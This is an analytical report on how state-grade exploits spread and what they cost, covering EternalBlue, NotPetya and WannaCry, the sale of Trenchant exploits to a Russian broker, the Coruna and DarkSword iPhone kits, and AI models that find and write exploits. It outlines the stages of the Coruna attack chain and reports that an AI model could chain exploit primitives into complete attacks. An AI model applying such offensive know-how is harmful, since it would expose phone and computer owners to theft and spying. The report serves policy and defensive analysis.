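The mining gangs of 2017 were in a similar position. Smominru's operators controlled half a million machines and could change the software on them by replacing files on the operators' own servers, and they used the machines to run miners. This is better evidence of motive than a lack of attacks would be, because it shows what capable criminals chose to do when they had the exploit and the access.

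Professional gangs seem to have been held back mostly by their own interests, but a lack of skill more plausibly limited individual hackers. Between 1998 and 2005, some individual hackers released worms to show off, to cause disruption or for no clear reason, and the prospect of arrest did not stop them. They released no worm on that scale after the leak, even though EternalBlue was free, and there are so many of these hackers that they are unlikely all to have lost interest.

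### BlueKeep as a test

BlueKeep, a Windows flaw found two years later, offers a partial test. It was in the feature that lets people control a computer remotely, and an attacker could exploit it without a password or any action by the user. Microsoft patched it on 14 May 2019, warning that malware could use it to spread from machine to machine as WannaCry had, and took the unusual step of issuing patches for Windows XP and other unsupported versions. Later that month the security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found nearly a million vulnerable machines.

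In September the developers of the Metasploit toolkit released a working exploit. By early November attackers were using it to install a cryptocurrency miner. The attack did not spread by itself, and no major worm followed.

BlueKeep did not produce a destructive worm, which suggests that a public exploit for a widespread flaw is not enough to produce one. However, the BlueKeep exploit was a poorer starting point than EternalBlue. It often crashed the computers it attacked, and the first public version required the user to specify details of each target by hand, which a worm would have had to do automatically. It also appeared almost four months after the patch, while the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue one month after its patch, so a worm built from the BlueKeep exploit would have had fewer machines to infect.

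BlueKeep is therefore evidence against the idea that any public exploit will lead to a major worm, but only weak evidence against Halstead and Righetti's narrower claim about elite exploits. It also fits the criminals' earlier behaviour, since the first people known to have exploited it on a large scale used it to mine cryptocurrency.

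## What the 2017 attacks cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost the world roughly $10 billion and WannaCry between $1 billion and $4 billion. They extrapolated both totals from a few victims with good records, mainly eight large companies and England's National Health Service. Other estimates for NotPetya range from $2.6 billion to $17 billion.

### Direct loss, indirect loss and loss to society

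Suppose malware shuts down a shipping company for two weeks. The company loses bookings and pays engineers to rebuild its computers. These losses are direct because they fall on the infected firm. A factory whose parts are stuck at the port suffers an indirect loss, even though its own computers still work.

Lost revenue usually overstates what society loses. If customers move $10 million of bookings to a rival, the rival gains the revenue the first company loses, and society loses only through the delay and any extra cost of switching. Other customers wait, so the company gets their money a few months late. It also saves the fuel it would have burned, so it loses less profit than revenue. Repair bills are a loss to society because the engineers could have been doing other useful work.

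Indirect losses are harder to measure. A factory's profits can fall for many reasons, so a researcher has to estimate what they would have been without the attack.

### NotPetya's largest known victims

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains its method. The study, *Pirates without Borders*, by the US Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), uses company filings and thousands of newspaper articles to identify firms that the worm hit. It excludes Ukrainian and Russian firms, as well as hospitals, government agencies and other organisations missing from its financial data, which leaves eight companies.

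| Company | Reported cost | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Customers of its TNT Express business still faced delays six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Spent $84 million on investigation and repairs, and lost sales |
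| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Stopped production, shipping and invoicing at several sites |
| Nuance (speech software) | $92 million | Lost $68 million of revenue and spent $24 million on repairs |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Lost email at some sites for days, which delayed €35 million of sales |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Had partly separate systems, which limited the damage |

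These direct losses add up to $1.8 billion. To estimate the indirect losses, Crosignani and colleagues examined 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. Using accounts from 2014 to 2018, they compared each affected firm with unaffected ones in the same industry, country and size group. They illustrate the method with two American medical equipment makers of similar size, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. If the first firm's profits fall after June 2017 and the second's do not, the attack on Maersk is the likely reason.

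The customers' yearly operating profits fell by 1.3 per cent of their assets relative to similar firms, a large drop given that the median firm in the sample earned about 5 per cent. Only customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected company's industry had measurable losses. Crosignani and colleagues found no clear effect on the affected companies' suppliers. They estimated the customers' combined loss at $7.3 billion and called that figure conservative.

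The evidence that customers lost money is stronger than the evidence that they lost $7.3 billion. The study estimates that their profits fell by 1.3 per cent of assets, but this is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 per cent. By the study's averages, the customers owned about $9 trillion of assets, so a 1.3 per cent loss would be nearly $120 billion. The averages produce $7.3 billion only if the customers lost 1.3 per cent of their profits, which seems to be how Crosignani and colleagues calculated it. The $120 billion figure also calls for some caution, because the statistical method gives small firms as much weight as large ones, and the largest firms own most of the assets. The dollar total therefore depends heavily on how the result is scaled up.

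### Why the total could be too high or too low

The direct and indirect losses total $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Halstead and Righetti give two reasons why this might be too high. First, some of the companies' lost sales went to rivals or came in later. Second, comparing customers can exaggerate the loss. If the equipment maker that uses Maersk loses orders to the one that uses Evergreen, the gap between their profits includes both one firm's loss and the other's gain.

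Crosignani and colleagues found that within six months of the attack, affected customers had formed 13 to 15 per cent more relationships with alternative suppliers than similar firms had. Some of the eight companies' lost business therefore probably went to other companies.

However, the study omits victims in Ukraine, where ESET found about 75 per cent of infections. Some of the supposedly unaffected firms may also have been customers of private companies that never reported an attack, which would make the measured gap too small. Halstead and Righetti adjusted the total for the missing Ukrainian infections and Ukraine's lower incomes, and got about $17 billion. They could not tell how far the opposing errors cancel out, so they settled on around $10 billion.

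Any total in dollars understates the harm to Ukraine. The country's finance minister put its loss at 0.5 per cent of national income, about $560 million, less than Merck alone reported. Yet a Ukrainian presidential official said that about a tenth of the country's computers failed that day and half of those were beyond repair. Income per person was ten to twenty times lower in Ukraine than in other affected countries, so the same loss in dollars did more harm there.

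### Two other estimates for NotPetya

The best-known figure, more than $10 billion, comes from the White House. Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed this official assessment in a WIRED article quoted by Xanni (2018). Halstead and Righetti could find no public calculation behind it. The figure is close to the academic study's $9.1 billion, but this is weak confirmation, because nobody outside the government knows whether the White House counted losses in Ukraine or losses to the victims' customers.

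Halstead and Righetti also made a cruder estimate of their own from Ukrainian officials' statements:

1. They divided the finance minister's $560 million by about 500,000 infections in Ukraine, which gives $1,100 per infection.
2. They adjusted this cost for income in each of the other affected countries. Germany's income per person was 17 times Ukraine's, for example, so they assumed that a German infection cost 17 times as much.
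3. They multiplied each country's cost by its estimated number of infections and added up the results, which came to $2.6 billion.

The inputs are poor. The infection count comes from one anonymous expert at a security company, who based it on the attacks he had helped clean up. The head of Ukraine's cyber police described the official loss figures as "rather arbitrary calculations". The result also looks too low. In 2023 dollars, the eight companies' reported losses and the minister's figure total about $2.8 billion, without counting other victims or any customers. The lower estimate could be right only if much of the companies' reported loss was not a loss to society.

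### WannaCry in the English health service

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and other NHS services, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but some shut down their systems as a precaution and others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

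NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated that the total, including operations, was about 19,494, assuming the usual number of follow-up visits for each first appointment. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had urgent referrals cancelled, and five hospitals sent some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England did not count cancelled appointments with family doctors, although Computer Weekly described the 19,000 cancellations that way.

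When the National Audit Office reported, the NHS had not calculated what the attack cost. Two estimates followed, of £5.9 million and £92 million.

The lower one comes from Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. They used hospital records to compare infected trusts with uninfected ones during the week of the attack. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients and cancelled about 13,500 extra outpatient appointments. Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost work at the NHS's standard prices:

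| Lost hospital work | Value |
|---|---|
| Inpatient admissions | £4 million |
| Outpatient appointments | £1.3 million |
| Visits to emergency departments | £0.6 million |

The £92 million estimate comes from *Securing cyber resilience in health and care*, an update by the Department of Health and Social Care. Digital Health (2018) reports that it consists of £19 million of lost output and £73 million of IT costs, mostly for restoring data and systems after the attack. Ghafur and colleagues left out IT costs, which explains about 85 per cent of the gap between the two estimates.

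The remaining £13 million comes from how each team estimated lost care. The department assumed that WannaCry had disrupted 1 per cent of all NHS services, including family doctors. Ghafur and colleagues measured actual changes, but only at infected hospital trusts. Their figure is the better guide to the hospital work lost at those trusts. The department's figure is closer to the full cost, although Computer Weekly called it a rough estimate. Barts Health, a London trust, put its loss at about £4.8 million, including outside experts. The total for all 34 infected trusts, including repairs, was therefore very likely above £5.9 million.

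Neither figure includes a monetary value for harm to patients. Ghafur and colleagues valued each cancelled outpatient appointment at about £96, regardless of how much the patient suffered from the delay. They found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, and NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. But Ghafur and colleagues note that deaths are a crude measure of harm, and they could not track complications or later delays in treatment.

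### WannaCry worldwide

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so they worked out a range. For the upper end, they assumed that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a NotPetya infection | $11.3 billion ÷ 664,000 infections | About $17,000 |
| Upper estimate for WannaCry | 230,000 infections × $17,000 | About $4 billion |

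The $11.3 billion is the academic study's total in 2023 dollars. Halstead and Righetti round it to $10 billion in their table. The rounded total would give $15,000 per infection and about $3.5 billion for WannaCry.

A WannaCry infection probably cost less than a NotPetya infection, because NotPetya made the whole disk unusable and WannaCry did not. The $4 billion ceiling is still not firm, because it depends on the uncertain NotPetya estimate and because some counts of WannaCry infections reach 300,000, which would raise it to about $5 billion. WannaCry also disrupted 46 NHS trusts that it did not infect, so costs do not depend only on the number of infections.

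The lower figure of $1 billion comes from scaling up Ghafur and colleagues' estimate, first to the whole English NHS and then to the world. Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in it because the scaling depends on subjective assumptions. They also calculated the NHS's loss as a share of its budget and applied that share to the world economy, which gives $4.4 billion or $68 billion, depending on which of the two NHS estimates is used. These results are probably far too high, because the method assumes that the average organisation suffered as badly as one of the best-known victims.

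Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA, 2022) also puts WannaCry's cost at about $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti traced that figure, and a competing estimate of $8 billion, to the insurance analytics company Cyence, but could not find its calculations. They estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have cost about $100 billion in 2017.

### Loss figures for older worms

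In Johansmeyer's dataset, some earlier worms appear far more costly than those of 2017. It puts the cost of SoBig (2003) at $65 billion and MyDoom (2004) at $67 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

Johansmeyer took many of the figures from news sites and company blogs, and he acknowledges that almost none of them come with an explanation of how they were calculated. Where sources disagreed, he used the highest figure. That suited his argument that, even on high estimates, cyberattacks cost less than many people fear, but it makes the dataset a poor guide to the cost of any one worm. Estimates for SoBig at a congressional hearing in November 2003, for instance, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The cost of the 1999 Melissa worm is more than $1 billion in one of Johansmeyer's sources, but more than $80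 million in its creator's plea agreement.

Many of the largest early figures came from the security company mi2g, which kept its model secret and stood to gain customers from alarming numbers. Its data imply that yearly losses from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. Over the same period, a survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found losses grew only 1.6-fold. If the dataset's total for 1999 is right and losses grew as the survey found, the total for 2003 would be $4 billion instead of $120 billion. The survey missed many losses, so it is a better guide to growth than to the total.

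Inflated figures also affect which worms pass the dataset's $800 million threshold. If the early figures are ten times too high, some of the 15 worms from before 2009 do not belong in the dataset, and the later fall in major attacks was less steep than it looks. The 2017 attacks, which Halstead and Righetti think may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever, would also stand out more.

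### How much of the damage the leak caused

Nobody has published an estimate of what the two attacks would have cost without the leak. WannaCry depended heavily on it, since earlier versions without EternalBlue had reached few victims. But on Halstead and Righetti's figures, WannaCry caused only about 10 to 30 per cent of the combined loss. NotPetya caused the rest, and it depended less on the leaked exploits because it could also spread with stolen passwords.

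Even a count of the machines NotPetya reached by each method would not settle the leak's share of the $10 billion, because it would understate the leak's importance. Some infections by password happened only because the worm had first used a leaked exploit to enter the computer that held the password.

Costs rise more slowly than infections. Halstead and Righetti suggest that a company may have to stop work once about a tenth of its computers are infected, so further infections add much less to its loss. If stolen passwords alone could have spread NotPetya to that share of Maersk's computers, the company might have lost nearly as much without the leak.

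Missing patches were another cause. The National Audit Office reports that every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most infected devices ran Windows 7. The health service's technology agency had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but some hospitals could not act on them for all their equipment, because only the manufacturer could update certain scanners that ran Windows XP. Better firewall settings would have protected even unpatched machines.

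These failures do not reduce the damage the leak caused. WannaCry needed both a working exploit and unpatched machines, so removing either would have prevented most of the loss. It therefore makes little sense to divide the loss between the NSA and the victims as if their shares had to add up to 100 per cent.

How much of the damage the leak caused also depends on what North Korea and Russia would have done without it. Even if North Korea could have made such a powerful exploit, which is doubtful, it had little reason to use it for ransomware that earned so little. Most of the $1 billion to $4 billion in damage from WannaCry therefore probably would not have happened without the leak.

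Russia, by contrast, could almost certainly make its own exploits, and it would probably have attacked Ukrainian companies in some form even without the leak. The leak could account for anywhere from a small part to most of NotPetya's $10 billion in damage, and the available evidence does not narrow this range.

Criminals' known gains from the leaked tools were much smaller than the losses from either worm. The Smominru botnet had mined at most $3.6 million by early 2018. Even the lowest estimate of WannaCry's cost is nearly 300 times that amount.

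However, this compares criminals' income with victims' losses, which can differ widely. WannaCry brought in at most $250,000 but cost its victims about 4,000 times that, even on the lowest estimate. Cryptocurrency miners probably did less damage per dollar they made, but nobody has added up their victims' losses.

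## Exploits sold, stolen and resold, 2022 to 2026

In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna. A suspected Russian espionage group used the kit that summer, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Nobody knows how the kit reached the criminals, but both teams that first analysed it suspect that someone resold it. The case of Peter Williams, an executive who sold American exploits to a Russian broker, shows in unusual detail how such a resale can begin.

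### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools. Trenchant sells only to the United States and its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), according to TechCrunch reporter Franceschi-Bicchierai. From April 2022 to August 2025, Williams used his access to the company's secure network to steal exploit components, the parts programmers use to build an attack. He sold at least eight to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg.

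The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia said the contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which Williams received $1.3 million. They also included regular payments to him for follow-on support. Exploits often need this support because a software update can break them even if it does not fix the flaw. Williams kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had interviewed him about the thefts.

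Williams admitted that he cost his employer $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That is about 27 times what he received. A thief can sell cheaply because someone else has paid for the research. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods.

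Baram doubted in 2018 that governments could prevent such losses, and Williams was a senior manager at one of the contractors they rely on. In a statement quoted in Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Williams wrote that he had been under professional pressure and suffering from anxiety. He did not claim a political motive, and he spent more than $715,000 of the proceeds on holidays.

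On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026) announced US government sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. The broker had offered millions of dollars for exploits that attack American software and said it would sell only to customers from non-NATO countries. It does not tell software makers about the flaws it buys, whereas the NSA did eventually warn Microsoft about EternalBlue.

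The Treasury Department said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not name. It also imposed sanctions on Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot gang who had worked with Operation Zero. Criminals have used Trickbot's malware in ransomware attacks on American hospitals. The broker may have a route to criminals through Kucherov, but the department did not say that the gang had received any of Williams's tools.

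The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates For Theft* (2026) describes all eight components as zero-day exploits. None of the American announcements identifies the products the exploits attacked or anyone hacked with them, so the damage to people outside Trenchant and its customers is unknown.

### Coruna's three known users

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published on 3 March, describes a kit of 23 exploits arranged in five chains. Between them, the chains could take over iPhones running any of the main versions of Apple's iOS software released from September 2019 to December 2023. Google saw three users in less than a year:

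| When | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | A small number of chosen people |
| Summer 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users in one area who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China | Anyone who opened one of many fake websites on a vulnerable iPhone |

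Google gives names beginning with UNC to groups it has not fully identified. The Ukrainian sites belonged to ordinary businesses, including local services and sellers of industrial equipment. Compromising sites that the targets already visit is known as a watering hole attack. Google worked with Ukraine's computer emergency team to clean up the sites.

The criminals' sites were in Chinese and mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and showed visitors a message urging them to return on an iPhone or iPad. The kit then attacked every vulnerable device that visited, wherever its owner was.

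### How the chain worked

When someone opens one of the fake exchange sites on an old iPhone, an invisible part of the page first checks the phone's model and iOS version. The kit stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features attackers often exploit, or if the person is browsing privately. Otherwise it selects exploits that suit the phone and uses them one after another, because Apple designs the iPhone so that a single flaw rarely gives an attacker control of the whole device.

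| Stage | What the exploits do | Number in the kit |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Read and change memory in the part of the Safari browser that displays web pages | 5 |
| Running code | Get past a check by the phone's processor that a program has not been tampered with | 5 |
| Escape | Leave the sealed-off area in which Safari handles web pages | 2 |
| Control of the core | Gain high privileges in the kernel | 6 |
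| Final protection | Defeat an extra layer that protects the phone's memory even from the kernel | 5 |

The attack needs no further action from her once the page has loaded. It takes seconds and gives no visible sign, according to the *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) by iVerify, a phone-security company that had been studying the kit independently.

Coruna works only if the target opens a web page, so it does not contain an elite exploit in Halstead and Righetti's sense, and its operators had to keep attracting visitors.

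Google called the software around the exploits "extremely well engineered". The software's developers had also written detailed explanations in native English. Anyone who obtained the full kit therefore got a system that chose and ran the exploits for them, much as FuzzBunch did for those who downloaded the NSA's tools.

### What the criminals changed

The criminals used the same exploits to deliver a payload designed to steal money. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the payload lacked the features it would expect from a surveillance company. The payload searched the victim's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the lists of recovery words that let anyone who has them empty a cryptocurrency wallet. It could also read QR codes in saved pictures and download extra modules aimed at 18 wallet apps.

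These modules logged their activity in Chinese. Some comments in the code contained emojis and were worded in a way that made Google suspect an AI model wrote them. If so, the criminals used AI for the payload, which has always been the cheaper part of such an attack, and got the exploits from someone else.

They once mistakenly used a version of the kit meant for testing, which left the exploits and the developers' code names unencrypted. Google learned the name Coruna from that version.

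Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that iVerify called the campaign the "first known mass iOS attack" of its kind and estimated that it had infected about 42,000 devices. That is roughly a sixth of the number WannaCry reached, and less than a tenth of the Smominru botnet at its largest recorded size. But a phone with a cryptocurrency wallet may be worth far more to a thief than an office computer useful only for mining cryptocurrency. The estimate also does not include how many owners lost money, and Google gave no figure for the amount stolen.

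iVerify went further and called this the first time that a tool developed by a state had reached criminals. That could be true only of phones. Criminals had copied Stuxnet's shortcut exploit in 2010, and the Adylkuzz gang was using the NSA's tools by May 2017.

### Whether Coruna was American

iVerify is not consistent about Coruna's origin. Its executive summary says in one place that the United States built the kit and in another that this is "very likely". On iVerify's page about detecting infections, the developer is only a probable "nation-state". Rocky Cole, the company's co-founder and a former NSA employee, told TechCrunch that an American origin was the best explanation so far but that he was not claiming it definitively.

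The most direct evidence comes from two former L3Harris employees who spoke to Franceschi-Bicchierai. One said that Coruna was "definitely an internal name of a component" at Trenchant and that many of the technical details Google had published were familiar. The other confirmed that some of those details came from Trenchant. Both knew the company's iPhone tools but spoke anonymously, and neither account establishes how much of the kit Trenchant wrote. L3Harris did not respond to questions.

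A second line of evidence comes from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Google found that two of Coruna's exploits attacked flaws that the campaign had also used. Kaspersky researcher Boris Larin at first objected that this proved little, because full details of both flaws had long been public and anyone could have used them.

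Kaspersky then examined the code and changed its view. Larin said in a Kaspersky statement that Coruna was a "continuously maintained evolution" of the Triangulation framework rather than a patchwork of public exploits. IT-Online reports that one of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one Kaspersky had caught in 2023, and that the other four use the same underlying code. The developers wrote two of those four after Kaspersky had exposed the campaign. Kaspersky was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in Coruna and Triangulation.

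This is strong evidence that the kit descends from a sophisticated spying tool, but it does not identify who was behind that tool. Around the time of Kaspersky's disclosure, Russia's Federal Security Service accused the NSA of hacking thousands of iPhones, but Kaspersky has never publicly attributed Triangulation to any government. The evidence that Coruna originated in the United States therefore comes mainly from the former employees.

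Other clues are weaker. Several of the exploits are named after birds, such as Cassowary and Sparrow, and a company that later became part of Trenchant once sold the FBI a tool called Condor, but many programmers use bird names. The comments are in native English, which fits a British or Australian author as well as an American one.

### Whether Williams sold it

No court document or government announcement says Coruna was among the tools Williams sold. The theory that it was depends on timing and on the people involved. Williams worked for the probable developer and sold exploits to a Russian broker while Coruna was in circulation. The broker resold them, and a suspected Russian espionage group was then found with Coruna. Patrick Gray, who presents a security podcast, said he believed Williams had sold the kit used in Triangulation, but he based this on "bits and pieces" of information that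 he did not specify.

Williams sold eight components and Coruna contains 23 exploits, but one component could hold several exploits, so the numbers do not settle the question. The order in which users appeared is harder to explain. The first user Google saw, in February 2025, was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian group. That customer might have been Trenchant's and using the kit legitimately, or it might have bought the kit from a reseller.

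There is some evidence that Williams's tools did travel that far. Prosecutors say he recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. Franceschi-Bicchierai suggests that Operation Zero could have sold Coruna to the Russian government and then to another broker, another country or criminals. Each step is possible, but nobody has published evidence for the last one.

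If the whole theory is right, a tool that Western spies used against Russian iPhones later passed through a Russian broker and was used against Ukrainians. Even if the theory is wrong, the case for calling Coruna a state-grade tool still rests on the quality of its code, its link to Triangulation and its use in two espionage operations before criminals used it.

### DarkSword

On 18 March 2026, two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google disclosed a second iPhone kit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) says that several unconnected groups had been using it since at least November 2025:

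- An unidentified group, UNC6748, attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a website that imitated Snapchat.
- PARS Defense, a Turkish commercial surveillance vendor, was connected with attacks in Turkey in November and with another customer's attacks in Malaysia in January.
- UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, attacked visitors to Ukrainian websites from December at the latest until March.

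Google thought that other vendors or attackers were probably using it too.

DarkSword used six vulnerabilities and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, a much narrower range than Coruna's, but it was far more current. Apple did not yet know about three of the six flaws when attackers began exploiting them. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had patched all of them by iOS 26.3.

The groups' mistakes suggest that they had acquired DarkSword without fully understanding it. UNC6748's copy checked the victim's iOS version but ran the same exploit regardless. The Russian group left a comment in its code showing that it did not know whether one of the kit's settings was still necessary. PARS Defense was more careful and encrypted the exploits on their way to the victim. Google concluded that each group had adapted the same code from DarkSword's developers.

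Coruna seems to have passed from one user to the next over most of a year. DarkSword's users appeared within about two months of each other, which looks more like a supplier serving several customers than a used tool being passed on. The Russian group may be an exception. Its version could not attack iOS 18.7, although the versions UNC6748 and PARS Defense used earlier could, so the group may have received an older copy or stopped receiving updates.

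Soon after Google's report, someone published a newer version of DarkSword on GitHub, according to 9to5Mac. Like the NSA's tools, DarkSword was now public. AppleInsider reported that the files included developers' notes explaining what the kit did and how. Similar instructions may have helped criminals adopt Hacking Team's exploit so quickly in 2015.

Researchers quoted in CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* feared that the leak would "democratize" attacks once reserved for states and put hundreds of millions of devices at risk. Those devices were phones running iOS 18, many of which could have been updated. The attack relied on a chain of flaws and failed if any one of them was patched, so a phone with the later iOS 18 patches was protected against the version Google had analysed, even before Apple fixed the final flaw.

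Apple spokeswoman Sarah O'Rourke said that keeping software up to date was the most important thing customers could do and that Lockdown Mode also worked against DarkSword. Apple published a support document with the same advice. For phones too old to run its latest software, it issued iOS 15.8.7 and 16.7.15, which protected them from the older flaws.

### The second-hand market

Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that Coruna's history suggested "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits", but the exploits Google found were no longer zero-days. On 22 January 2024, Apple had patched the newest of the flaws that let Coruna into a phone. The surveillance company's customer was still exploiting that flaw 13 months after the patch, and the criminals almost two years after it.

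An exploit can keep its value after Apple has patched the flaw because some buyers don't need a particular victim. A spy service wants to enter the phone of a specific minister or general, who may well install updates promptly, so the exploit is much less useful to it once a patch is out. A thief can target anyone whose phone is out of date. If one in a hundred visitors to a malicious website has an old version of iOS, the thief can make money from that visitor.

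A patch also removes the first owner's main reason to keep an exploit secret, which is that every extra user raises the chance that a defender will notice the attack and report the flaw. Once the flaw is patched, the owner has less to lose by selling copies. Similar reasoning applies to Russia's use of EternalBlue in 2017.

The size of the market is unclear. iVerify, which sells protection against toolkits for taking over iPhones, says about half a dozen of them are circulating on the market at any time, but it does not list them. Coruna, DarkSword and the South Korean broker's use of Williams's code are separate signs that such trade exists. Only the Williams case has produced contracts and prices, and those were for a first sale.

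Some of what is sold or stolen remains useful after any one flaw is patched. Google warned that several groups now had advanced techniques from Coruna that they could combine with newly discovered flaws. The kit contains reusable parts for getting past Apple's protections, and Google could not say which version of iOS, if any, had stopped some of them. A buyer who finds a new way to exploit Safari might therefore be able to reuse these parts instead of building the rest of the chain from scratch. This still takes skill, and neither of Google's reports describes the Chinese criminals doing it.

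### Comparison with 2017

| | EternalBlue | Coruna | DarkSword |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it spread | Leak, after at least one earlier capture | Unknown, probably resale | Probably sales to several customers, then a leak |
| Time to criminal use | 18 days or less from the leak | About ten months from the first known use | No criminal group among the users Google named |
| Known recipients | Anyone who downloaded it | Three | At least four, then anyone |
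| Age of the flaws | Patched one month before the leak | Newest way in patched almost two years before the criminals were seen | Three of six unpatched at first use |
| Known damage | Part of $11 billion to $14 billion from the two worms | Cryptocurrency thefts of unknown value | Spying on an unknown number of people |

The ten-month figure for Coruna is a minimum. Some of its exploits target software from 2019, and Kaspersky found a related kit in 2023, so the original developers may have had parts of Coruna for years before criminals got them.

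Private sale limited the number of attackers. Thousands of people could try the NSA's tools over Easter 2017, while Google found three groups with Coruna. Those groups were not necessarily less dangerous, because a public leak reaches many curious beginners, while a buyer has to spend money and usually plans to earn it back or use what it learns.

The difference in damage is due more to the exploits themselves than to how attackers obtained them. EternalBlue suited a worm, whereas Coruna reached only people who opened a particular website on a phone that had missed almost two years of updates. Coruna's operators also had no reason to destroy anything because, like the mining gangs of 2017, they did better if their victims noticed nothing.

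Coruna's closest parallel from 2017 is Adylkuzz. In both cases, the operators attached a money-making payload to exploits they could not have been expected to write. Coruna passed from espionage groups to a gang that used it for ordinary theft, which is what people usually mean when they warn that state weapons will reach criminals. Cole described Coruna to WIRED as the "EternalBlue moment" for phones, and iVerify explained the reference by pointing to WannaCry. WannaCry is a weaker comparison because North Korea launched it, so in that attack one state's tool reached another state.

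Coruna shows that by 2025 at least one criminal gang could get state-grade exploits that nobody had published. Adylkuzz left this open, because the gang behind it used tools that were free to everyone. Coruna therefore extends the second premise of the argument from precedent beyond leaks. It also gives the third premise some support, since no criminal group is known to have built an iPhone kit of this quality itself. However, the gang stole from individual phone owners, and nothing in the case suggests that it wanted to cause, or could have caused, disruption on the scale of the two worms.

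## AI models that find and write exploits, 2025 and 2026

The Chinese gang that used Coruna in late 2025 seems to have had AI write part of its payload, but it got the exploits from someone else. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could also write exploits. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and software developers. That autumn, attackers using publicly available models broke into South Korean banks and Latin American foreign ministries.

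### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview for about a month, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. The company found that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, since patched, was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Within a few weeks Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical.

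*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two further skills that worried Anthropic's researchers more. The model could turn a flaw into an exploit primitive, a small thing that an attacker can make the target do reliably, such as reveal one part of its memory or overwrite another. It could then combine several primitives into a complete attack. One primitive is rarely enough by itself, and most of the work in a kit like Coruna is making the parts fit together.

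The model's 181 Firefox exploits come from a test in which Anthropic gave it and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the same vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the small programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. These figures count successful attempts, not different flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports that the new model took control of ten fully patched programs, making them run instructions of its choosing. Earlier models had achieved at most a single, less serious crash.

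It is harder to work out how many of the model's exploits were elite in Halstead and Righetti's sense. The Firefox exploits were not, because they require the victim to open a web page. Exploits for operating systems may or may not qualify, so thousands of zero-days could include many elite exploits or very few. Even a few would matter, because elite exploits are so rare.

Older tests no longer help much in settling this, because the model scores close to the maximum on almost all existing cybersecurity benchmarks, and they can't measure ability beyond that. *Section 3*, a summary of part of the system card that Anthropic published with the model, reports these scores.

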